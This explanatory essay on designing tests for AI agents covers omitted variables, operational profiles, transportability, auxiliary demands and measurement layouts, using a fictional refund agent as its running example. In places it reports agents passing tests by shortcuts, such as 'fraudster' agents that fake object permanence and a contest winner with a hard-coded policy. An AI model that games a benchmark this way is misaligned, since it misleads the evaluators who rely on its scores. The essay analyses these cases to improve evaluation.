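# Choosing the conditions for testing AI agents, and how an incomplete choice misleads

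## What an agent test varies, holds fixed and leaves out

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by acting on an environment. Most agents today combine a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, stores its memory and turns its output into actions. Firms use agents to write code, look things up and deal with customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tries out changes to its live customer-service agents on simulated conversations first.

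An evaluator tests an agent by setting it a task, letting it act and checking the result. The evaluator also chooses the conditions the agent works under, such as who the customer is, what the database holds and whether the tools respond. Nobody can try every combination, so evaluators vary a few conditions, hold some others constant and don't consider the rest. How useful a test score is depends a good deal on which conditions fall into each group.

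### A refund agent and its situation

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds in its chat window. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The agent has to find out who she is, look up the order, check the shop's rules, get her consent to a particular refund, send the instruction to the payment service and tell her what happened.

The shop is fictional, but similar tests exist. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a retail domain with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and a written policy, all deliberately simpler than a real shop's. The agent must look up the customer by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. It may accept a return only if the order's status is "delivered", and the refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. A language model plays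 the customer (a simulated user), and afterwards a program compares the database with the single correct end state.

"The agent" here means the model and the scaffold together, as it does in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* instead distinguishes scaffolding from harness, and warns that many of these terms have no universally accepted definition. For testing, a new scaffold makes a new agent. Nubank's developers kept the same model, GPT-5.2, through several versions of one agent while they changed the architecture around it, and a score for one version would not necessarily apply to the next.

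The situation is everything outside the agent that can affect whether it succeeds in one episode, meaning one conversation from first message to last. It includes the customer, the order records, the shop's rules and the payment service. Code that formats a request to the payment service is part of the scaffold, but whether the service answers is part of the situation. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which is mostly about robots, draws a similar line and places even the hardware outside the agent.

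A situational variable is a feature of the situation that can vary, and a level is one of the values the evaluator tests. For the refund agent, one such variable is the state of the payment service, and its levels might be "works", "refuses with a clear error" and "times out without revealing whether the money moved".

The choice of levels can change the finding. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2, and most of their 15 models kept nearly all of their accuracy. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) used a fault that is harder to handle, in which the agent tries to change a record and gets an error that leaves unclear whether the change went through. The weaker models in their test failed about a third of the tasks they had previously passed.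 The comparison is loose because the two tests also differ in tasks and models, but "the tool fails" is still too broad to treat as one condition.

The evaluator's model of the situation consists of the variables, their levels and the relations the evaluator assumes among them. These relations are easy to overlook because most of them are assumptions that something makes no difference. An evaluator who tests refunds on kettles and lamps, and then reports on "household goods", has assumed that the agent handles refunds on toasters the same way. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) call this a uniformity hypothesis in *Situation coverage*, a report on testing autonomous robots. An evaluator who treats two situations as equivalent is predicting that the robot will behave the same way in both, or at least fail in the same way. They give the example of a courier robot whose designers never thought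 of snow. To avoid a pile-up ahead, the robot veers off the road onto snow that its software mistakes for grass, and cannot stop. Testing would not have caught this if the testers had not thought of snow either.

### Varying, fixing and leaving unrecorded

An evaluator can do three things with a situational variable.

She can vary it. With the refund agent, she might run the kettle conversation once with a working payment service and once with a service that times out. Rabanser and colleagues did this kind of testing on the customer-service tasks in τ-bench. They injected faults, had a model write five paraphrases of each instruction, and changed the tools' naming conventions and data formats. Most models coped well with the faults and the format changes, but sensitivity to paraphrase differed much more from model to model.

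The tester can hold a condition fixed at a level she has chosen and written down. Testers often do this with the simulated customer. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives every agent in its business-workflow benchmark the same simulated customer, who has no tools, cannot see the company's records and stops after at most ten follow-up turns. This makes the comparison fair, because no agent gets an easier customer. But the scores only describe how agents perform with that customer, so a shop whose customers ramble or lose patience has to argue separately that the ranking holds for them.

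The tester can also leave a condition unrecorded. Suppose nobody who built the refund test considered whether customers understand the shop's vocabulary, such as the difference between a return and an exchange. Each simulated customer will still understand it to some degree, probably well, because people who know the shop wrote the prompts. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, acknowledges that it does not explicitly model the gap between expert and novice found in most customer support.

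A variable that the evaluator forgot can look the same in the test log as one she deliberately fixed, since both stay constant. But she can state the level at which her result holds only for the variable she fixed. If the forgotten variable also affects success, it is an omitted variable, and it can bias the score without any sign of this in the results.

### From one situation to a success rate

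An agent succeeds in a situation $s$ with probability $p(s)$. Success is probabilistic because language models can produce different output from identical input. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that passes one task 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. When Yao and colleagues repeated a τ-bench task, the customer's prompt and the database's behaviour stayed the same and only the sampled wording changed. The share of successes over many repeats therefore estimates $p(s)$ for that situation.

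A shop owner cares about all the situations her agent will meet. The conditions of use are those situations together with how often each occurs. If $q(s)$ is the share of episodes in use that have situation $s$, then

$$R_{\text{use}} = \sum_s q(s)\,p(s).$$

In words: multiply the chance of success in each situation by how common the situation is, and add up. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the equivalent sum for failures and takes it from software reliability engineering, where the name for $q$ is the operational profile. A test score has the same form. If the evaluator runs situation $s$ in a share $t(s)$ of her trials, the score she should expect is

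$$R_{\text{test}} = \sum_s t(s)\,p(s).$$

The agent contributes $p(s)$ to both sums. The weights come from the customers in one case and from the evaluator in the other. Some invented figures for the refund agent show how much that can matter:

| Situation | $p(s)$ | Share in use | Share in an even test | Share in an easy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund to a valid card | 0.95 | 80% | 33.3% | 100% |
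| Original card closed | 0.70 | 15% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Payment service times out | 0.40 | 5% | 33.3% | 0% |
| **Overall success rate** | | **88.5%** | **68.3%** | **95%** |

All three totals are arithmetically correct, but only the first gives the share of the shop's refund conversations that will go well. To compute it, the evaluator needs to know how often cards are closed and payments time out, which can't be learned by testing the agent. Zhao cites a real case with the same structure. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A weighted average of the two scores can fall anywhere between them, depending on how often users are assumed to ask each kind of question.

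Real situations are too numerous to list, so evaluators group them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends groups whose members are about equally difficult, built from features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available. The $p(s)$ of a group is then an average over everything that differs within it, and it can hide large differences. Zhao reports work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older open model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that meant the same thing. If an evaluator had put those prompts in one group, the average would have depended as much on the mix of formats as on the model.

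The success rate also depends on how people oversee the agent. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, defines reliability as the probability of success on a randomly drawn piece of work under a given policy for human oversight. It treats reliability as a property of the people and the software together. If a clerk reviews every refund above a certain amount, the shop's success rate may rise even though the agent has not changed.

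### Performance and competence

Suppose the refund agent passes 48 of 50 test conversations. That result is its performance. Its competence is what it could do across a stated range of situations. For example, it might correctly refund delivered orders for any customer who can give an email address. In the notation above, claiming competence means claiming that $p(s)$ is high for every situation in the range, including those nobody tested.

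The distinction between performance and competence comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky drew it in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes it as the difference between what a system does and what it knows, and uses infants as an example. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists show them an object that floats without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. Their clumsiness with toys had hidden what they knew about gravity.

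For testing agents, it is more useful to define a capability by success than by knowledge. *Just aware enough* (2026) takes such a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin. As the paper summarizes it, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed, under appropriate conditions, when it "tries". Whether a model has a capability therefore depends heavily on which conditions count as appropriate, and someone has to specify them.

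A test score can overstate or understate ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from nerves, and criticizes language model researchers for worrying almost exclusively about the cheat. Both errors occur in tests of agents. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found that an agent could fail through no fault of its own when a task asked for a script without naming a file path but the grader expected a particular one. In Anthropic's experience, when a strong model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken.

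The best example of undeserved success comes from τ-bench itself. Yao and colleagues deleted the shop's policy from the agent's instructions and reran the retail tasks. The success rate of GPT-4o, the best model they tested, fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Most of its passes evidently did not require the policy, so they were poor evidence that it could follow one. On the airline tasks, whose rules are harder to guess, deleting the policy cut the rate from 33.2% to 10.8%.

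*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) stresses that nobody observes competence directly; an evaluator infers it from performance. The inference needs a premise about which untested situations resemble the tested ones, and that premise can only come from the evaluator's model. If all 48 successful customers opened with their order number, the claim about "any customer" assumes that the order number makes no difference. Another thousand conversations of the same sort would reduce the statistical error but would not test that assumption.

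When people see someone do one task, they often infer what else that person can do. They are usually right, because they have a reasonable idea of which abilities go together in people. Israelsen and colleagues quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2023 that this habit does not transfer to AI systems. They propose judging an agent only together with its task and context, and stating the range of conditions the judgment covers. For example, a properly limited claim about a self-driving doughnut truck that has to evade a motorcycle gang specifies the road network, a range of 80 km, a payload of 200 kg, a top speed and the temperatures at which the roadside sensors work. Such a claim can still be wrong, but a reader can see which situations it leaves out.

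### What the test is for

Which conditions an evaluator should vary depends on whether she wants to estimate average success in use, find failures, or learn what causes them. A test that works well for one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

To estimate how often an agent will succeed in use, a test needs situations in roughly the proportions in which customers bring them. Zhao sketches such a claim for a customer-support system that handles billing disputes, where a version is accepted only if, with 95% confidence, the probability of a serious failure in one conversation is below 2.5%. If the test conversations are independent draws from real use, 119 in a row without a serious failure would be enough. Most of those conversations would be routine, and the test might well find no new fault.

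Someone hunting for failures would instead give the refund agent many cases with closed cards, duplicate orders or customers who change their minds halfway. Zhao compares the two aims to a driving examination and a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the pupil does badly.

The number of faults found this way is a poor measure of reliability. Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, which Zhao recounts, found that about a third of the observed faults were so rare that each would cause a failure on average once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

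The two aims are easy to confuse. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and adds that turning user-reported failures into test cases keeps a suite close to actual usage. Such a suite does match actual usage in the kinds of task it contains, but not in how often each kind occurs, because the customers whose refunds went through never filed a report. Its pass rate therefore doesn't estimate how often the agent succeeds in use.

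Finding the cause of an agent's failures takes a comparison. A representative sample of refund conversations might contain a dozen failures, most of them during payment time-outs, but time-outs may cluster on sale days, when customers are also angrier and orders larger. To separate these possible causes, the evaluator runs a paired test, in which the agent does the same task twice with one condition changed. With enough repeats to rule out luck, she can trace a difference in the results to that condition. Lia and Dipta's benchmark works this way. Each task has a clean version, versions with a single hazard planted in the surroundings, and a version with every hazard that fits the task, while the instruction and the correct end state stay the same. Averaged over 16 models, the pass rate fell by more than half between the clean version and the one with every hazard. Since the task itself did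 not change, its difficulty cannot explain the drop. But the figure does not predict results for any particular shop, because the experimenters decided how often the hazards appeared, and in use that depends on the shop's customers, tools and correspondents.

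## How a missing variable leads to a wrong conclusion

Suppose the order number affects how often the refund agent succeeds, but its evaluator never thought of it. When a customer quotes the number, the agent looks up the order and succeeds 95% of the time. Without it, the agent has to work out which of several purchases the customer means, sometimes picks the wrong one, and succeeds 55% of the time. The colleagues who wrote the test customers had the order records open, so only 5% of the test customers leave the number out, compared with 40% of customers in the real chat window. These figures are invented to show where the error comes from.

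### The size of the error

Call "no order number" the hard level of the variable and "order number given" the easy level. Let $t$ be the share of test conversations at the hard level and $q$ the share in use. With only two levels, the weighted sums for the test and for use become

$$R_{\text{test}} = (1-t)\,p_{\text{easy}} + t\,p_{\text{hard}}, \qquad R_{\text{use}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{easy}} + q\,p_{\text{hard}}.$$

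Subtracting the second from the first and collecting terms gives

$$R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{use}} = (t - q)\,(p_{\text{hard}} - p_{\text{easy}}).$$

The error in the test result is the difference in how often the hard level occurs in the test and in the shop, multiplied by the difference in the agent's success rate between the hard level and the easy one. For the refund agent, this is $(0.05 - 0.40) \times (0.55 - 0.95) = 0.14$, which is the gap between its 93% success rate in the test and its 79% success rate in the shop.

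Whether the score is too high or too low depends on how many of the test conversations leave out the order number. If an evaluator looking for failures had left it out of 70% of them, the score would have been 67%, which is 12 points too low.

With 1,000 test conversations, the score of 93% has a margin of error of only about 1.6 points either way, but the true score in actual use lies far outside that range. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on online experiments, compares this to research on observational data, where even an estimate from millions of records is credible only under assumptions that connect the records to the question.

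The problem is visible in the test data only if the evaluator recorded whether each customer gave a number. About 70 of those 1,000 conversations fail, and in 22 or 23 of the 70 the customer gave no number. Conversations without a number therefore make up a twentieth of the test but account for a third of the failures. An evaluator who had not recorded this variable would see 70 failures with no obvious pattern.

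### When two agents change places

The shop is also considering a second agent, which asks every customer for an email address and a purchase date and ignores the order number. It succeeds 88% of the time whether or not the customer gives an order number.

| | Number given | No number | Test score | Success in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Second agent | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

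The first agent leads by five points on the test but trails by nine in use. The two are level when 17.5% of customers omit the number, so the right choice depends on whether the share of the shop's customers who omit it is above or below that figure.

An unrealistic test can rank agents wrongly if the missing variable affects one agent more than the other, so it isn't enough to defend the test by saying that its scores are only meant for comparing agents. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the changes in success that the hard level causes in each agent, the error in the difference between their scores is $(t-q)(d_1-d_2)$. Had the second agent also lost 40 points without the number, both scores would have been 14 points too high and the ranking would still have been correct. An unequal effect like this is an interaction between the agent and the variable. Such interactions are common enough to worry about,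 as the uneven effect of paraphrasing in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed.

### When leaving a variable out does no harm

The error is zero if either factor in the formula is zero. For the second agent, one factor is zero because the order number has no effect on its success, so an evaluator can overlook the order number and still get the right score.

The other way is for the test to include the hard level as often as it occurs in real use. If the evaluator draws her test conversations at random from the shop's real ones, the mix will be about right for every variable, including those nobody has thought of. But random sampling only makes the average accurate. A correct figure of 79% still doesn't show that the success rate is 55% for customers without a number, and it will go out of date if customers' habits change.

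The formula's most important assumption is that the agent does equally well at a given level in the test and in use. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), the link between test and use can fail because the mix of inputs changes or because the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. The formula covers only a change in the mix. Suppose real customers without a number also describe their purchases more vaguely than the test customers do, so that the agent succeeds with only 45% of them. Success in use is then 75%, and of the 18-point gap, 14 points come from the mix and 4 from the vagueness. The vagueness is a second omitted variable, and the errors from several omitted variables can add up or partly cancel.

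The formula also treats the share $q$ as a fixed fact about the customers, but in a conversation it may depend on the agent and the shop. If the agent asks for the number, more customers will find it. If the shop adds a box for it to the chat window, $q$ might fall from 40% to 5%, and the old test score would become correct without any change to the test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* makes a similar point about open-ended conversation, where later inputs depend on the model's replies, the interface and the workflow. Writing down a probability distribution over inputs does not show that future users' inputs will follow it.

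### Carrying a result from the test to use

Once the evaluator has noticed the order number, she can correct the score. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of causal transportability sets out when such a correction is legitimate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the theory's subject as the conditions under which a causal relationship learned in one setting still holds in another.

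The evaluator starts by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the refund case, arrows run to "refund succeeds" from "customer gives order number" and from "which agent". She then marks every variable whose behaviour differs between the test and the shop. She marks the order number, because real customers omit it more often. She leaves "refund succeeds" unmarked, which assumes that the agent does equally well in both places with customers who give the number, and equally well in both places with customers who don't. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theory takes such a diagram, experimental data from the first setting and observational data from the second. It either produces a formula for the wanted quantity or proves that there is none.

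For the refund agent, the formula is a weighted sum, $0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.55 = 0.79$. The shop can get this figure without trying the agent on real customers. It only has to count how many customers quote their order number, which it can do from old chats with human clerks.

Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, simulated an experiment on AI assistance in code review to test ways of correcting for an unrepresentative sample. Inexperienced reviewers in the simulation benefit most from the assistance and are also the easiest to recruit, so the experiment exaggerates the benefit for the profession. About 175 of the 1,000 simulated reviewers took part, and the true average benefit was 16.7 on an arbitrary scale. Over 50 runs, the plain difference between the assisted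 and unassisted groups was far too large, and a regression that assumed a straight-line effect of experience was still too high. Two transportability methods, which used the distribution of experience in the whole population, gave estimates around the true value, although the estimates from one of them varied widely.

This correction reweights the participants, giving more weight to kinds of people who were rare in the experiment. The result can be unstable, as the refund test shows. Each conversation without an order number counts eight times ($0.40/0.05$), and each of the others counts about 0.63 times. Only about ten conversations in a test of 200 lack the number, so the corrected estimate depends mostly on those ten. Its margin of error is roughly 12 points either way, compared with 3.5 for the uncorrected score.

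If the test had included no such customers, no weighting could have corrected the result. Frattini and colleagues require that every kind of subject in the target population have some chance of entering the experiment, because no statistical method can recover the effect in a group that nobody sampled. They also require that the effect be the same inside and outside the experiment once the listed variables are held constant, which fails if an unobserved variable changes the effect. They built their simulation so that only experience changed the effect. Transportability therefore can't reveal an omitted variable, but it does require the evaluator to state which differences between test and use she believes matter. A colleague can then look at the diagram and ask about vague descriptions.

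Felekis and colleagues point out that the classical theory is of little use when no formula exists or when there are no data from the target setting yet. A formula may not exist, for instance, when an unmeasured factor such as social status affects both who receives a medical treatment and how well they recover. In these cases they calculate an interval instead of a single value. In their tests on synthetic data and one ecological data set, the intervals contained the true value as long as they allowed for a shift as large as the real one.

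A rough version of the same idea is often enough for an agent test. Suppose the shop has not yet opened its chat window and can only guess that 20% to 50% of customers will omit the number. The first agent would then succeed 75% to 87% of the time. The second would succeed 88% of the time anywhere in that range, so the shop can choose it without knowing the exact share.

These methods are still rarely used. Frattini and colleagues knew of no earlier use in software engineering, and *Causality is Key* finds that interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, has largely not adopted them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that transportability gives stronger formal results than other approaches, but for a narrower kind of generalization. By that paper's standard, a causal claim about the new setting would have to meet the causal requirements, and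 general evidence of robustness could not replace them.

### Failing for some other reason

The errors so far concern how often an agent succeeds. An evaluator can measure the success rate correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what the agent can do.

Suppose that to issue a refund, an agent must apply the returns policy and write the payment instruction in the exact form the payment service accepts. It applies the policy correctly 95% of the time and writes the instruction correctly 60% of the time. If the two are independent, its success rate is $0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.57$. An evaluator who built the test to measure policy-following will read 57% as poor policy-following, but an agent that applied the policy correctly 60% of the time and wrote the instruction correctly 95% of the time would get the same score.

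If she acts on this mistake, she will miss most of the possible improvement. Training the agent until it applies the policy perfectly would raise the overall success rate only from 57% to 60%, while raising its success with payment instructions to 95% would bring the overall rate to about 90%.

Developmental psychologists know that young children often fail a test for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure, such as misunderstanding the question or forgetting part of it. Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They distinguish these auxiliary demands from the difficulty of the skill being tested. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while putting the sum in a story also requires the model to read the story.

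Hu and Frank compared pairs of methods that are meant to test the same ability but make different demands on the model. One of their items says that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat, then asks for the price of the coat. The right answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting. In the more demanding version, the model has to write out the answer. In the less demanding one, the researchers check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the tempting one. In another pair, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or compared the probabilities it assigned to the sentences themselves.

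The study covered 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. However, in the Pythia family, the gap between writing and choosing answers hardly changed with size, and on puzzles like the one about the coat, the link with size was not statistically significant. Guessing may also explain part of the gap in those puzzles, since a model that picks blindly between two answers is right half the time, while a model that writes an answer blindly is almost never right. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because both methods offer two options. The models are old and small by current standards, but a demand that hurts weak models more than strong ones will still exaggerate the difference in the ability being tested.

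*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent example, citing work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues on false-belief tests, which check whether a model can keep track of a character's mistaken belief. A base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format but still show this ability in the probabilities it gives to different continuations.

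*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the general error of taking every failure on a test of some ability as a sign that the model lacks it. Extra task demands can cause such failures, and so can limits on computation. The same model can fail a problem when allowed only a little "thinking" text and solve it when allowed more, so an evaluator who sets a low limit to save money has fixed a condition that may determine the result. A third cause is interference inside the network, where a cruder method that the model has also learned disrupts one that would have worked.

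The bias is anthropocentric because people tend to overlook demands that are trivial for them. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at grammatical agreement in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen gave models a few worked examples in the prompt, they did as well as the people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the related habit of measuring machines against an inflated picture of human competence, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". For example, a researcher might expect near-perfect grammar from a model but excuse people's errors as slips.

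One objection is that this makes failure too easy to explain away, because someone can always find an auxiliary demand to blame. A dispute about analogies shows how hard the matter can be to settle. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance at completing letter patterns. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did much worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Whether counting is part of the analogy or an extra demand depends partly on what one means by analogical reasoning. But the reply can be tested by giving a model the tool, since a model that still fails when it can count must be failing for some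 other reason.

How a shop should read the result depends largely on the purpose of the test. If real refunds also require an exactly formatted instruction, customers will experience the 57% even if the agent understands the policy. The shop still needs to distinguish errors in understanding the policy from errors in formatting the instruction, so that it knows what to repair. It also needs this distinction when the extra requirement exists only in the test, for example because the grading program requires a format that the real payment service does not.

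### An experiment with known abilities

An evaluator can separate two abilities by adding tasks that need only one of them. If the agent still applies the policy correctly when a form generates the payment instruction, the evaluator can rule out the policy as the main cause of the agent's failures. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a statistical method and tested what happens when the user leaves out a variable.

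Their method uses what they call a measurement layout. The researcher first labels every task with its demands, such as how far away a reward is or whether an obstacle hides it. She then writes down how each ability and demand combine. Usually the chance of coping with one demand is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{demand})}},$$

which is one half when ability and demand are equal and rises towards one as ability exceeds demand. Ability therefore has the same unit as demand. An agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres almost always reaches much nearer rewards, reaches those at 20 metres about half the time, and almost never reaches those much farther away. Where a task requires several abilities together, the researcher multiplies the chances, as with the policy and the payment instruction. She can also add biases, such as a habit of turning left, and a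 term for random noise.

The agent's abilities are unknown at first, so a computer applies Bayes' rule to the agent's record of passes and failures to estimate which abilities would make that record likely, and how uncertain each estimate is. If an agent fails to find a hidden reward but does well on long routes and on tasks that tax its memory, the most likely explanation is that it lacks object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects continue to exist. Once the computer has estimated the abilities, it can use the same equations to predict results on new tasks. The list of demands and the equations are an evaluator's model in mathematical form, and anything missing from them is an omitted variable.

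Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a simulated 3D arena. Nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so the researchers could not check their estimates. They therefore split into two teams for a second study. Team A invented 30 synthetic agents, each a rule for generating passes and failures on a battery of more than 2,000 tasks. Team B received the results without the rules, built a measurement layout and tried to work out what each agent could do. Both teams knew the battery beforehand, so Team B had a better idea of what might matter than an outside evaluator would.

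Team B described about three quarters of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, such as lava or ramps.

Team B's layout did worse where Team A had used a feature that the layout lacked. For example, Team B had left out the colour of the objects that hide rewards. Agent 8 passed 10% of the tasks in which a strongly green object hid the reward and 95% of the others. Team B concluded that the agent had a slight problem with lava, which had nothing to do with its failures. Burden and colleagues suspect that chance patterns in the data misled Team B.

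Agent 23 is the clearest case. Team A built it to find hidden rewards in "cup" tasks but fail almost all other tests of object permanence. In a cup task, the reward drops out of sight and the agent has to choose one of three ramps. Team B's layout had no variable for the type of task, so the failures counted as evidence that the agent was weak in object permanence and bad at handling platforms.

In their reply to this result, Burden and colleagues call the assessment not unreasonable, because the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. An agent that can only do cup tasks and an agent that cannot cope with platforms would produce much the same results on them. This is fair to Team B, but it moves the fault from the layout to the battery. Adding task type to the layout would probably not have been enough. Someone would also have had to build cup tasks with platforms,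 or other tests of object permanence without them. (Test designs that tie two conditions together in this way create the same difficulty wherever they occur.)

The layout predicted agent 23's results almost perfectly, even though it misdescribed the agent. Burden and colleagues held back a fifth of the tasks and scored the predictions by their average squared error, where 0 is perfect and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. For agent 23, the layout scored 0.012, against 0.250 for a prediction from the agent's overall pass rate. The held-back tasks came from the same battery, so cup tasks and missing platforms still occurred together. On a cup task with a platform, Team B's account would predict failure, but the agent's rule would produce a pass.

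Team B also wrongly credited the two "fraudsters" with object permanence. These agents had none and simply went to where they had last seen the reward. That strategy works on every task in the battery except some of those in which the lights go out while the reward is still rolling, and the battery had only 36 object-permanence tasks of that type. One fraudster passed 99% of all tasks and the other 94%. In the omitted-variable formula, the hard level was "the last-seen place is wrong", which made up under 2% of the test, so an agent could fail every such task and hardly lower its score. Burden and colleagues suggest giving those tasks more weight in the inference, but this requires someone to have thought of the agents' strategy.

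They also measured the typical error in each estimated ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all 30 agents and for the 13 that Team A had built only from features in the layout.

| Ability | All 30 agents | The 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |
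| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |

For object permanence, the ability the battery was meant to test, the error for the 13 was less than half the overall figure, which puts the error for the other 17 agents at about 0.35. This is good evidence that missing variables damaged the estimates, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the 17 differed from the 13 in other ways too. Some were stranger, for example. The 13 also didn't have a lower error for every ability. Their error for memory was about the same, and their error for vision was larger.

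### Measurement layouts in 2025 and 2026

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have since applied measurement layouts to real agents in *Beyond the high score*. They studied a 23-team contest in Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds in which agents can cooperate or compete. The top-scoring entries tended to earn high scores in scenarios that demanded no cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner reportedly used a policy hard-coded for particular worlds. Someone who wanted a cooperative agent and picked the winner might therefore have chosen badly, for the same reason as the shop that picked the first refund agent.

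Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, did something similar for agents built on language models. All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2, so only their scaffolds differed. The organizers labelled each type of scenario with the abilities they thought it required, and did so before the contest so that the results could not influence the labels. According to the layout, skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and a simple baseline agent. The layout predicted performance better than a constant guess, but so did an ordinary linear regression on the same labels. The labels clearly carried information about performance but, as with agent 23, good predictions do not establish that the layout has identified the right abilities.

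The largest recent application is a scheme for deciding which work to give to AI. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) assembled 19,535 test items from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate how much each item requires abilities such as memory, planning and social understanding. They estimated a profile for each of six Google and OpenAI models from the items it passed and failed, then compared the profiles with what 410 employees said their work required. All six profiles showed strength in factual knowledge and language and weakness in reasoning about objects and their interactions.

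The scheme has to assume how abilities combine. Performance could depend on the average ability, if strengths make up for weaknesses, or on the weakest one, if they don't. Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 agents with known ability profiles and checked how well the method recovered them. They then chose a rule between these extremes because it made the abilities easier to tell apart on their test items. They leave open whether abilities combine this way in real tasks.

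This check is easier to pass than the two-team experiment. Prunty and colleagues generated the simulated results with the same equations they later used to interpret them, so none of the 20 simulated agents could, like agent 23, depend on a feature the equations lacked. They acknowledge that the check shows only that the method can recover profiles when its assumptions hold.

The cups-and-platforms problem also occurs on a larger scale. Difficult items tend to require many abilities at once, which makes it hard to tell which ability a failure reflects. Prunty and colleagues dealt with this by merging 16 abilities into 8 groups whose demands usually occur together. The estimate for object permanence, on average the lowest of the eight, was still strongly correlated (0.73) with at least one other estimate. They recommend using the scores to decide which tasks are worth a pilot, but still running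 the pilot.

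## Listing the conditions that could matter

Before deciding which conditions to vary, an evaluator should list all the candidates, including those that look unimportant, because no weighting formula can correct for a variable that nobody has named. If she later removes a condition from the list, a colleague can see that decision and question it, which wouldn't be possible if the condition had never been listed.

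### Beginning with the claim

The list depends on what the shop wants to claim about its agent after the test. A usable claim might be that version 3 of the refund agent correctly settles refund requests of up to $200 that customers make in the chat window. "Version 3" fixes the model and the scaffold, and "in the chat window" rules out phone calls. "Customers" covers everyone who can open the window, including people the designers did not have in mind.

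*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because the same harm can have different causes and consequences in different applications. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. By that reasoning, the shop needs a new list of conditions if it lets the same agent cancel subscriptions.

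A change of task doesn't always require a new list. Israelsen and colleagues note that their self-driving doughnut truck could probably deliver bread or medical supplies in similar circumstances. A later instruction to save fuel or avoid potholes is more likely to cause problems if the designers did not plan for it. For the refund agent, switching from kettles to toasters probably matters less than a new rule to offer store credit first.

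### The operational design domain

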